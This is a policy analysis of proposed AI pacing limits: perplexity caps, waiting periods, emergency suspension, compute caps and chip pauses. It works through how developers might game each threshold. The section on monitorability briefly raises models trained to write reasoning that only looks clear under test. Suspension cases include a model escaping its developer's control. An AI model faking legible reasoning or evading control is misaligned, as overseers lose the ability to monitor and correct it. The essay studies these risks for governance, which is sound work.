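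Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model learns to do this in pretraining by guessing each next piece of a very large body of text and code. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, draw out particular skills. The proposed score describes the model after pretraining, usually called the base model.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea with two principles. They wanted evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly. They also wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. Permission to pass the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

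Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first, because a model's score doesn't show how it compares with a person.

### What the proposal leaves open

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman and Brockman did not specify this either. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that failed to comply. However, Stanciuc reports that labs would agree on ways to check each other's safety claims. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

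OpenAI was more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing. It also raised the possibility of capping how much frontier capability grows each year, which would leave no fixed level for developers to stop below. In September 2026 Pachocki still wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety commitments, according to the summary of his essay in AInauten's *An Alien Mind*.

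Without a penalty, nobody can say how large this notch would be. A developer that broke a voluntary limit might lose little more than its reputation.

The proposal is also milder than a halt that stops everyone once a single model meets the trigger. A developer at the limit could keep training models within it, and its rivals could continue until they reached the limit too. The leader would lose some of its lead while it waited, so nobody would gain much by reaching the limit first once it was in force. But if the agreement exempted existing models, developers would have a reason to finish one beyond the limit before it took effect, much as Japan insisted in 1921 that its battleship Mutsu was already complete.

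### From log-perplexity to perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score depends on the probability that it gave to the one that actually came. The formula in *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* is equivalent to

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

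perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. Suppose a model has to predict a short line of code, "return total / count", one token at a time.

| Correct token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| / | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| count | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The last column averages 0.83, which is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3. A model that always chose among 2.3 equally likely tokens would score the same. Most of the column's total comes from the division sign, the only token to which the model gave a low probability.

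OpenAI's published figures must be logarithms of perplexity, though news reports often call them perplexity scores. They are all below 1, and the lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, 2026). The table converts them on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as AI researchers normally do for this measure.

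| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 |

If the logarithms were to base 2, the first three perplexities would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69. The models would rank in the same order, but an agreement would have to specify the base, because 0.70 in natural units is 1.01 in bits.

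Lower scores are better, so a limit at 0.70 would cap progress by setting a minimum score. Developers would comply by staying above 0.70, and any bunching would appear just above it.

### How well the score suits a limit

Developers could aim at a log-perplexity value much as they can aim at a compute threshold. Pretraining consists of reducing this kind of error, so a developer can measure it repeatedly during a run and stop at 0.705. Models could therefore cluster tightly just inside the limit, which would not be feasible if the trigger were set on a broad test of capability.

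The score also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations does not capture. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called it a much better basis for pacing than compute because efficiency gains have contributed a great deal to recent progress. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, published in his newsletter thezvi.

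Pachocki favors a limit on pretraining loss because he thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from progress in pretraining, and that the score should stay informative after other tests become too easy. He associates a score of 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with useful step-by-step reasoning, and scores below 0.8 with major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

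That is a reason for caution near 0.70, but it doesn't show that danger begins there. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would arrive at which scores. His sequence also comes from one company's models during years when everything about them was improving. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows the lower score caused them.

Andrew O'Shei, an engineer, objects more broadly in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), arguing that predicting a sample of text well doesn't correlate cleanly with autonomy or the misuse of tools. He would instead test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind for a narrower point, that a low score doesn't prove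 a model is accurate. A model can learn to predict a common mistake well. This matters less for a limit on general ability than for a claim that a model is reliable.

Mint's *Explained* quotes another weakness that Pachocki lists. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach this floor, each small drop in the score should bring a larger gain in intelligence. If the floor were 0.50, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same move would remove 55 percent. Developers agreeing to a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know how large an improvement they were permitting.

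### Capability that the score does not count

Training a model to reason at length before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity, although Pachocki says this training drastically increases capability. In the perplexity test, the base model predicts the next token of an existing text without reasoning first.

Mowshowitz reads the published curve as showing little difference in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

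Over the same period, the programming tasks that models could complete became much longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates of task length, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The estimate was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was half that of Claude Opus 4.6, or about 6 hours, which is 90 times GPT-4's. The recent estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but even 5 hours is 75 times GPT-4's estimate. A limit on log-perplexity set slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of this increase.

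This shows that steering is possible, but not that OpenAI moved its effort to avoid a limit, because no limit on perplexity existed. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI saw its first convincing results from reasoning training in mid-2023, more than three years before Pachocki proposed such a limit.

There were also commercial reasons for the shift. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed by large training runs. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which disputed this for Anthropic and said the company had used a successful large model to improve a smaller one that was cheaper to run. On either account, developers found a profitable way to improve their models without releasing a better base model. AI developers would therefore already have an alternative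 in place when a limit arrived, whereas Nvidia shifted the H20's strengths to memory bandwidth after the government restricted processing performance.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape, including the flat stretch, was an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test data. He separately worries that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If pretraining improved more than the curve suggests, later training accounts for less of the models' progress. The basic problem would remain, because reasoning training still doesn't lower the score.

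### Comparing developers' scores

The tokenizer affects the score because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte file of code into 300 tokens, and a model scores 0.91 on it. Its total error is 300 × 0.91, or 273. Another tokenizer uses longer tokens and divides the same file into 280. A model that predicts the file equally well with this tokenizer scores 273 / 280, or 0.975, which makes it look almost as weak as GPT-3.5.

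Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total error by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total error / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.394. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that developers might need to report this figure in future because they use different tokenizers.

Microsoft could already compare its models with OpenAI's. Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is direct because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave it permission to use the test data. Suleyman called this access a special case and said other comparisons would need different data.

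The test data are a harder problem than the tokenizer. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival's model trained on other companies' code would probably predict OpenAI's programming style less well, so it could score worse without being less capable. Measuring loss in bits per byte would not correct for this. How well a model predicts company code is also a narrow basis for a limit meant to cover knowledge of biology or skill at persuasion.

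Publishing scores has so far received more support than limiting them. Suleyman backed OpenAI's transparency and committed Microsoft to sharing its pretraining progress, but in the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he didn't promise to stop at any score. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. He acknowledged that securities law might make this risky for Anthropic until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends. Until more companies publish, outsiders can't tell which company a limit at 0.70 would stop first.

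### When developers want a worse score

Developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want a model to look worse than it is. They could use the weaknesses in comparability to comply nominally.

A developer could do this easily by using a tokenizer with longer tokens. In the example above, a model that scores 0.68 with the first tokenizer, and so breaches a limit of 0.70, would score 0.73 with the second and comply. A developer could also leave code resembling the test set out of its training data, so that the model predicted that code poorly but was otherwise unaffected. Both would be reporting responses, like a French employer's choice to declare 49 workers. Measuring loss in bits per byte would prevent the first method. Test data from many fields, kept by an outside body and changed regularly, would make the second harder.

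The timing of the test also matters. Pachocki notes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between training phases. A developer might measure its base model's loss at 0.705, then train the model on billions more pages of text and classify that stage as fine-tuning. To prevent this, an agreement would have to require a new measurement after any further training on ordinary text.

### A developer at 0.76 with a limit at 0.70

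If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70 and made their scores comparable, a developer whose best base model scored 0.76 could still make its systems more capable in several ways.

| What the developer does | Log-perplexity | What would detect the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrains a better base model and stops just short | 0.705 | The score itself |
| Adds reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 0.76 | Tests of mathematics, coding and long tasks |
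| Lets the model compute longer before answering | 0.76 | The same tests with the longer computing time |
| Gives the model better tools and supporting software | 0.76 | Tests using the developer's own best software |
| Adds biology text to the training data | About 0.76 on code | Biology tests, or a score on biology text |
| Makes an equally good model cheaper and runs more copies | 0.76 | Records of the computing used to run models |
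| Develops new pretraining methods on small models | Above 0.70 for each model | Audits of the research |

The ceiling would allow substantial improvement from pretraining alone. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.705 is about 70 percent as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and if Pachocki is right about the floor, a reduction of the same size may now bring more capability than it did then.

The most obvious way for a developer to keep improving a model after that is reinforcement learning. Tests could detect the gains, but less precisely than log-perplexity measures pretraining. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI changed only the supporting software and found that GPT-5's score on a coding test moved by up to 11 percentage points and another model's by up to 15. A developer could use weaker software for an official test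 and stronger software for its own work. Regulators could measure log-perplexity precisely, but it would miss much of the progress, and the results of broader tests would be easier to dispute.

The effect of these added tests depends on whether they have their own limits. Pachocki and the later statement mention other measurements but don't specify which would apply or how much each would count. If only log-perplexity had a fixed limit, most of the activities in the table would remain unrestricted. Separate limits on several tests would leave a developer fewer ways to improve a model without reaching a limit, though it could still work on skills that none of the tests covered. Altman and Brockman expect that applying the standards will require "some degree of judgment", which would let an evaluator object to a gain that no formal test covered.

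The research in the table's last row may matter most in the long run. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. A limit on finished base models would not stop a developer from finding those advances on small models and saving them. Once the limit rose, the developer could apply them all in one training run and far exceed the old limit before anyone had tested a model in between.

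### The milestone for going further

The condition for lifting the limit would also be a threshold, but one that developers would want to reach. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Pachocki, propose a measure that could help define that threshold. They designed three kinds of evaluation to assess how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, from its written reasoning.

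If a passing score allowed developers to continue, results might cluster just on the passing side, much as taxpayers would move up to a cutoff if reaching it lowered their tax bill. A developer might pass by making its models easier to monitor, or by training them to write reasoning that only looked clear during the test.

The milestone might also discourage some steering. Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile under different training procedures. A developer that did heavy reinforcement learning while at the limit could make its models harder to monitor and delay its own permission to continue. This deterrent would be strongest if each developer had to reach the milestone with its own models. But Pachocki describes the milestone as progress in "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which could mean a single achievement for the whole industry. In that case,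 a developer would keep all the benefit of the extra training but share the delay with its rivals.

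## Waiting periods, emergency suspension and a default ban

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits based partly on time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for an American law on frontier AI. Three cover risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two could slow developers down or stop them.

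*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei on the first of these, a waiting period. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities".

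The second would let the government block a model's training or deployment if the model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A government agency would set the thresholds.

### What a waiting period delays

Research continues during the wait, because the developer can still use its previous model. The time lost depends on how much faster the work would have gone with the new one:

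delay = length of wait × (1 − pace with old model ÷ pace with new model)

Suppose the old model lets researchers work at 1.5 times their unaided pace. The table gives the delay in days for three possible successors.

| Pace with new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times unaided | 2.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 times unaided | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 15 times unaided | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

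A waiting period is therefore a small burden when models improve gradually and a much larger one when a model improves greatly on the last. It also limits how often the cycle can repeat. If a developer needs each model to help build the next, it can complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its models, so the rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls this optimistic, since it assumes no progress during the waits. With the smallest improvement in the table, six waits would gain only 14 days.

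His other objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. Anthropic argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and says it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as a trial. But the 14-day rule restricts very little for now, because it allows 26 generations a year, far more than any company currently trains at the frontier.

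### Which models wait, and which work is exempt

Neither "significantly greater capabilities" nor "advances the frontier" is defined by a number. If the law set a numerical threshold, it would apply to the improvement from one model to the next, and a developer could stay below it by taking smaller steps. Suppose an improvement of 10 percent counted as significant. Ten successive models that each improved by 5 percent would never trigger a wait, but their combined improvement would be 63 percent. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

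Anthropic's 14-day waiting period starts when training ends, but developers save working copies throughout a long run. A copy saved three weeks before the end might be nearly as capable as the finished model, and the quoted wording does not clearly stop a developer from using it for research immediately. A developer could also train a model to be much better at AI research and no better at anything else, then cite its overall test scores as evidence that it had not advanced the frontier.

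Marketing gives developers some reason not to understate an improvement. A company that tells customers it has built the most capable model in the world will find it awkward to tell a regulator that the model is an ordinary update. But this doesn't apply to models a company uses only internally, which are the most likely to speed up its research.

Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work, according to Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog. Some of the resulting change in behaviour would be welcome. If a developer uses its best new model for safety research for two weeks because nothing else is allowed, it is directing its effort as the rule intends.

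But the same work can serve both purposes. A tool for finding out why a model deceives its users may also show why it fails at mathematics. A developer can use difficult new tests to measure a dangerous ability, then train its next model on similar tasks. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and more useful for research. These projects would be hard to classify even for an honest developer, and a dishonest one could mislabel some of them. The American rule on rented computing has a similar weakness in its exemption for recommender systems.

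Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that he does not say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. Writing in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the broader system of reports and evaluators would have much force. He thinks a company could easily game a required risk report, and says developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

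Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic ever believes it can't build AI safely, but that he doesn't explain how the company would find that out. This matters more for the conditional halt than for the waiting period, because the waiting period ends on a fixed date, while somebody has to decide when safeguards have caught up with capabilities for the conditional halt to end.

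A developer has little reason to give up capability to avoid a 14-day wait. A mandatory 90-day wait that an agency could extend would be a larger notch, especially for a developer with a big lead in automated research. Even then, the developer would probably lose less by breaking a large improvement into smaller ones than by forgoing it.

### A court order against an imminent threat

Anthropic had been more cautious in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress earlier in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October, describes a narrow emergency power. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model only if great harm was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon,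 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

A danger can therefore fall outside the power because of its kind, its size or its timing. The cases below are invented, and the last column shows how the terms CNA reports would apply to them.

| Case | Why it is inside or outside | Could the court suspend the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has escaped and may shut down a power grid this week, at a cost of $5 billion | Meets every condition | Yes |
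| The same model is likely to cause that damage in two years | Not imminent | No |
| A cyberattack may injure 30 hospital patients and cost $600 million | Too small | No |
| A model gives a group what it needs to kill 500 people with nerve gas | Chemical, not biological | No |
| A model helps a government rig an election | No category | No |
| A model doubles the pace of AI research | No category | No |

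Amodei's waiting period addresses the last case. Anthropic based the bill on a framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The framework lists automated research as one of four categories of risk, because faster research could make the other three worse, but the reported grounds for suspension leave it out. A court could act once a self-improving model was about to escape, but that might be too late.

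Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the company took the damage and casualty figures from California law. In that law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, the figures define a catastrophic risk, which need only be "foreseeable and material". But under the draft bill, a court can suspend a model only if the risk is imminent.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the July attack on Hugging Face shows the thresholds are too high, because the harm it caused was far below both. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed by a leading developer has reached the thresholds. But the draft's test is the harm a model threatens to cause, not the harm it has already caused. A minor break-in could therefore still persuade a judge that a much worse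 one was imminent, though proving this in time would be difficult.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the draft makes that proof even harder. The department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer. Calvin also objects that the draft would stop states from suspending models themselves. Eight states are already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

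There are good reasons to restrict such a power. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model, and customers lost access for 19 days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says the United States has no clear public process for restricting a private company's model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft is too weak in several respects but accepts that a president could abuse a broader power against a company he disliked. Mowshowitz would still let the government suspend a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible.

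Cimino agrees that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. He also points out that the draft covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as public releases. Mowshowitz calls this a big improvement, since a dangerous model can do harm without going on sale.

### How a developer would avoid a suspension

The casualty threshold would not produce bunching like that of French firms with 49 employees, because nobody can design a model to threaten 49 people instead of 51. A developer has more influence over the evidence. Under the draft, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so an evaluator that kept asking for more tests would not yet have to report anything.

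Developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock warns that without government licensing, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome reviews. Anthropic's June framework called this problem evaluator shopping and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent the problem.

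Cimino describes the target of suspension as a model with both dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A developer could therefore avoid suspension by improving its safeguards without making the model less capable. Lawmakers would want this, provided the safeguards also worked outside the evaluator's tests.

The main rival bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), also relies on the idea of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Bullock says it gives the government a stronger emergency power. Its compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The revoked executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. Counting this later training would discourage a developer from training a model to just under 10²⁶ operations and then adding most of its capabilities.

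### Prohibiting first

Unlike waiting periods and emergency suspensions, which let developers build until something triggers a halt, a default ban prohibits development from the start. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Governments would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

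A ban of this kind could remove the reward for approaching a trigger. Under a conditional halt, each company has a reason to get as close to the trigger as it can before the halt begins. If governments set a limit well below what developers have already built, a new model just under the limit would be worse than those already in use, so a developer would gain nothing by reaching the limit first.

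But the open letter gives no measurable limit. A developer could say that its next model was not superintelligent, and nobody could show otherwise until after training. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 bases its limits on training compute instead. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. It would also require monitoring of any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

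The main cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. xAI's Grok-3 used about 460 times as much compute as the cap allows. At first, developers would have no incentive to build right up to such a low cap, but that could change as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a developer could match Grok-3 within the cap after about nine years. If it fell by two thirds a year, this would take less than six years. Developers would then have a reason to train models just below the cap. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research into better training methods, but inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than large data centres.

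Chip owners could also bunch just below the threshold of 16 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. An unmonitored group of chips would need five years to reach the cap on training new models, but only six months to reach the cap on further training of existing ones. Someone with a good existing model could therefore exceed the cap on further training without owning enough chips to be monitored. Several groups of 15 chips in different buildings could do it sooner if their owner found a way to combine the results.

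Even so, crowding below a low cap is less worrying than crowding below a trigger at the frontier. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP would remain far behind today's best models for some years, while a model just short of a capability trigger would be almost as dangerous as one that reached it.

### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", a ban on producing chips capable of training frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The pause might last ten years, according to a Nautilus interview with two of the researchers.

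The proposal depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the most advanced machines for printing them, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. Existing chips would need separate controls until they wore out or became obsolete. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that owners would have trouble hiding most of them because expensive equipment leaves a trail of sales and tax records. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A country hiding a similar training run would have to pretend for all that time that the chips were doing something else.

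Three of the authors, writing in Mint, think the United States and China could sustain such a pause because each would lose the other's cooperation if it cheated. They acknowledge that a small training run on one computer might be impossible to detect, that hiding violations would become easier as training grew more efficient, and that a pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips. The plan also assumes that each government wants to pause if it can verify that the other is doing so.

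A chip ban would make it pointless to race towards a capability trigger, because nobody would have the machines to reach it. But the ban would have to define a restricted chip, and companies could design around the definition, as Nvidia did with the H20, which complied with limits on processing performance but was unusually good in ways the rule didn't restrict. A manufacturer might similarly offer an "inference-only" chip that was slow at training but still usable for it, and a developer could try to compensate with more chips and better software.

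How easily it could do so depends on how narrow the permitted class is. One version in the proposal permanently builds an approved model's weights into the chip, which leaves little room for training because the chip can't run a modified model. A more general inference chip would leave much more, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model many times to produce attempts at a task. A developer could do that part on permitted chips and update the model on a small stock of older ones. It could also use cheap inference chips to improve existing models' answers without any training, by letting them reason for longer.

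The three researchers would consider allowing internationally governed sites where scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared work. These sites would preserve some useful research but create another boundary, between permitted science and frontier development. The researchers also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists. That prospect would give each developer more reason to finish a model before the pause began.

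### The case for tripwires

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would still object if every relevant country and company took part. Full participation would remove the first reason but not the other two. A hardwired pause would preserve the benefits of existing models but delay any medical or scientific advances that depended on better ones.

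Supporters of tripwires want restrictions to follow evidence of danger. They usually propose if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model reaches a stated capability must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that developers should adopt such commitments before anyone knows exactly where the thresholds belong. He reasons that regulation based on poorly understood risks could obstruct progress needlessly, but waiting for mature research could take decades and leave people exposed to serious danger.

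Karnofsky compares early commitments to the first version of a software product. A company tries them, finds out what doesn't work and revises them. He would judge companies less on the rigor of the first version than on how often they revise it and whether they settle the open questions they list. On this view, setting a threshold in the wrong place is a normal part of learning, whereas a treaty with the wrong cap could take years to renegotiate.

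A company that is free to revise a threshold can also use that freedom to escape it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not fully defined the fourth level when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally promised.

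Anthropic made that change seven months before it released the model, so it may have been an honest improvement. But to an outsider, it would look much the same if a company had relaxed a threshold because it was about to reach it. Lawmakers could require an independent body to approve revisions, or forbid a company from loosening a threshold that its next model was likely to reach. Either rule would slow the learning that Karnofsky wants.

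A tripwire also works only if evidence of danger appears before the harm, and even careful tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. A compute cap or a chip ban doesn't depend on detecting a dangerous ability first, but it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones. The choice between a tripwire and a cap or ban depends largely on how much warning developers expect, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

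## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for halt triggers

The table compares the cases with the limit on log-perplexity that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed.

| Case | Measured quantity | Cost of crossing | Control over the quantity | Who measures it | Response seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British VAT | Yearly turnover | Tax on sales, a light burden for firms that sell to other businesses | Fairly fine | The firm | Stopping short, slower growth, some under-reporting |
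| French labour law | Employees | About a fifth of one worker's yearly wage at 50 employees | To a single employee | The employer | Under-reporting, a disputed amount of stopping short, mostly crossing |
| American mergers | Price of the deal | A review, and perhaps the loss of the deal | To the dollar | The merging companies | Stopping short, partly by moving payment outside the price |
| Cruisers after 1922 | Tons | A near-ban on building the ship | Within about 10 percent | Each navy | Building up to the limit, under-declaring, steering to other ships |
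| AI chips | Processing performance, transfer rate, density | A licence that the government mostly refused | Within 2 percent | The manufacturer, joined by outside laboratories in 2026 | Stopping short, steering |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Evaluations, reports, security | Within a few percent | The developer | Crossing, lobbying to move the line |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Judged capability | Safeguards, restricted features | Poor | The company, with some outside review | Crossing, weakening the consequences |
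| Proposed common limit | Log-perplexity | Not stated | Fine | Not settled | None yet |

Whether a firm stays below a threshold seems to depend on how much it must give up to do so, as well as on the burden of the rules above it. Some French employers seem to have stayed at 49 workers to avoid a small cost, while frontier developers crossed the EU threshold despite much heavier duties. To stay below, the employers had to give up only a worker or two, but xAI would have had to give up nearly all of Grok-3's training compute.

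A halt trigger at the frontier would put every leading developer just below a threshold, like the French firm with 49 employees. Each would reach the trigger within a model or two, and each could avoid it by giving up a fairly small gain. That alone makes stopping short more likely than it was under the EU Act, and a halt would also be a heavier burden than the Act's requirements.

Under-reporting appeared where the regulated party did the counting and outsiders rarely checked. Nvidia slowed its chips rather than misreporting their speed, probably because any buyer could measure it. Steering appeared where the rule didn't cover a good substitute, such as memory bandwidth for a chip or rapid-firing smaller guns for a cruiser.

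The table probably overstates how often companies avoid thresholds in general, because economists and historians tend to study the thresholds where they expect avoidance. It also contains no close match for a capability trigger, which would combine very severe consequences for crossing it, poor control over whether a model crosses it, measurement largely by the developer, and a test that leaves out many skills. A small mathematical model can show how the severe consequences and poor control interact.

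### One more training run

Suppose a regulator measures capability in points and a halt begins at 100. The halt would cost a developer as much as losing 40 points of progress. Each training run adds 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer keeps the gain even if the run crosses the trigger. These numbers are invented for illustration. The developer looks one run ahead and trains again as long as

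average gain > 40 × chance of crossing

With an average gain of 12 points, the developer accepts any chance of crossing the trigger below 30 percent. From 85 points, a run crosses the trigger only if it adds at least 15, which is 3 more than average, or 0.6 standard deviations. If gains follow a bell curve, this happens 27 percent of the time. The expected loss is 0.27 × 40, or about 11 points, so the developer goes ahead. From 86, the chance is 34 percent and the expected loss is nearly 14 points, so it stops.

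The next table adds a developer that trains in small runs of 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, and one that loses 10 points' worth of business to a rival if it holds back.

| Developer | Gain from another run | Highest chance it accepts | Runs from as high as | Chance of crossing from there | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs | 12 | 30% | 85 | 27% | 86 |
| Small runs | 3 | 7.5% | 94 | 7% | 95 |
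| Large runs, with a rival | 12 + 10 = 22 | 55% | 88 | 50% | 89 |

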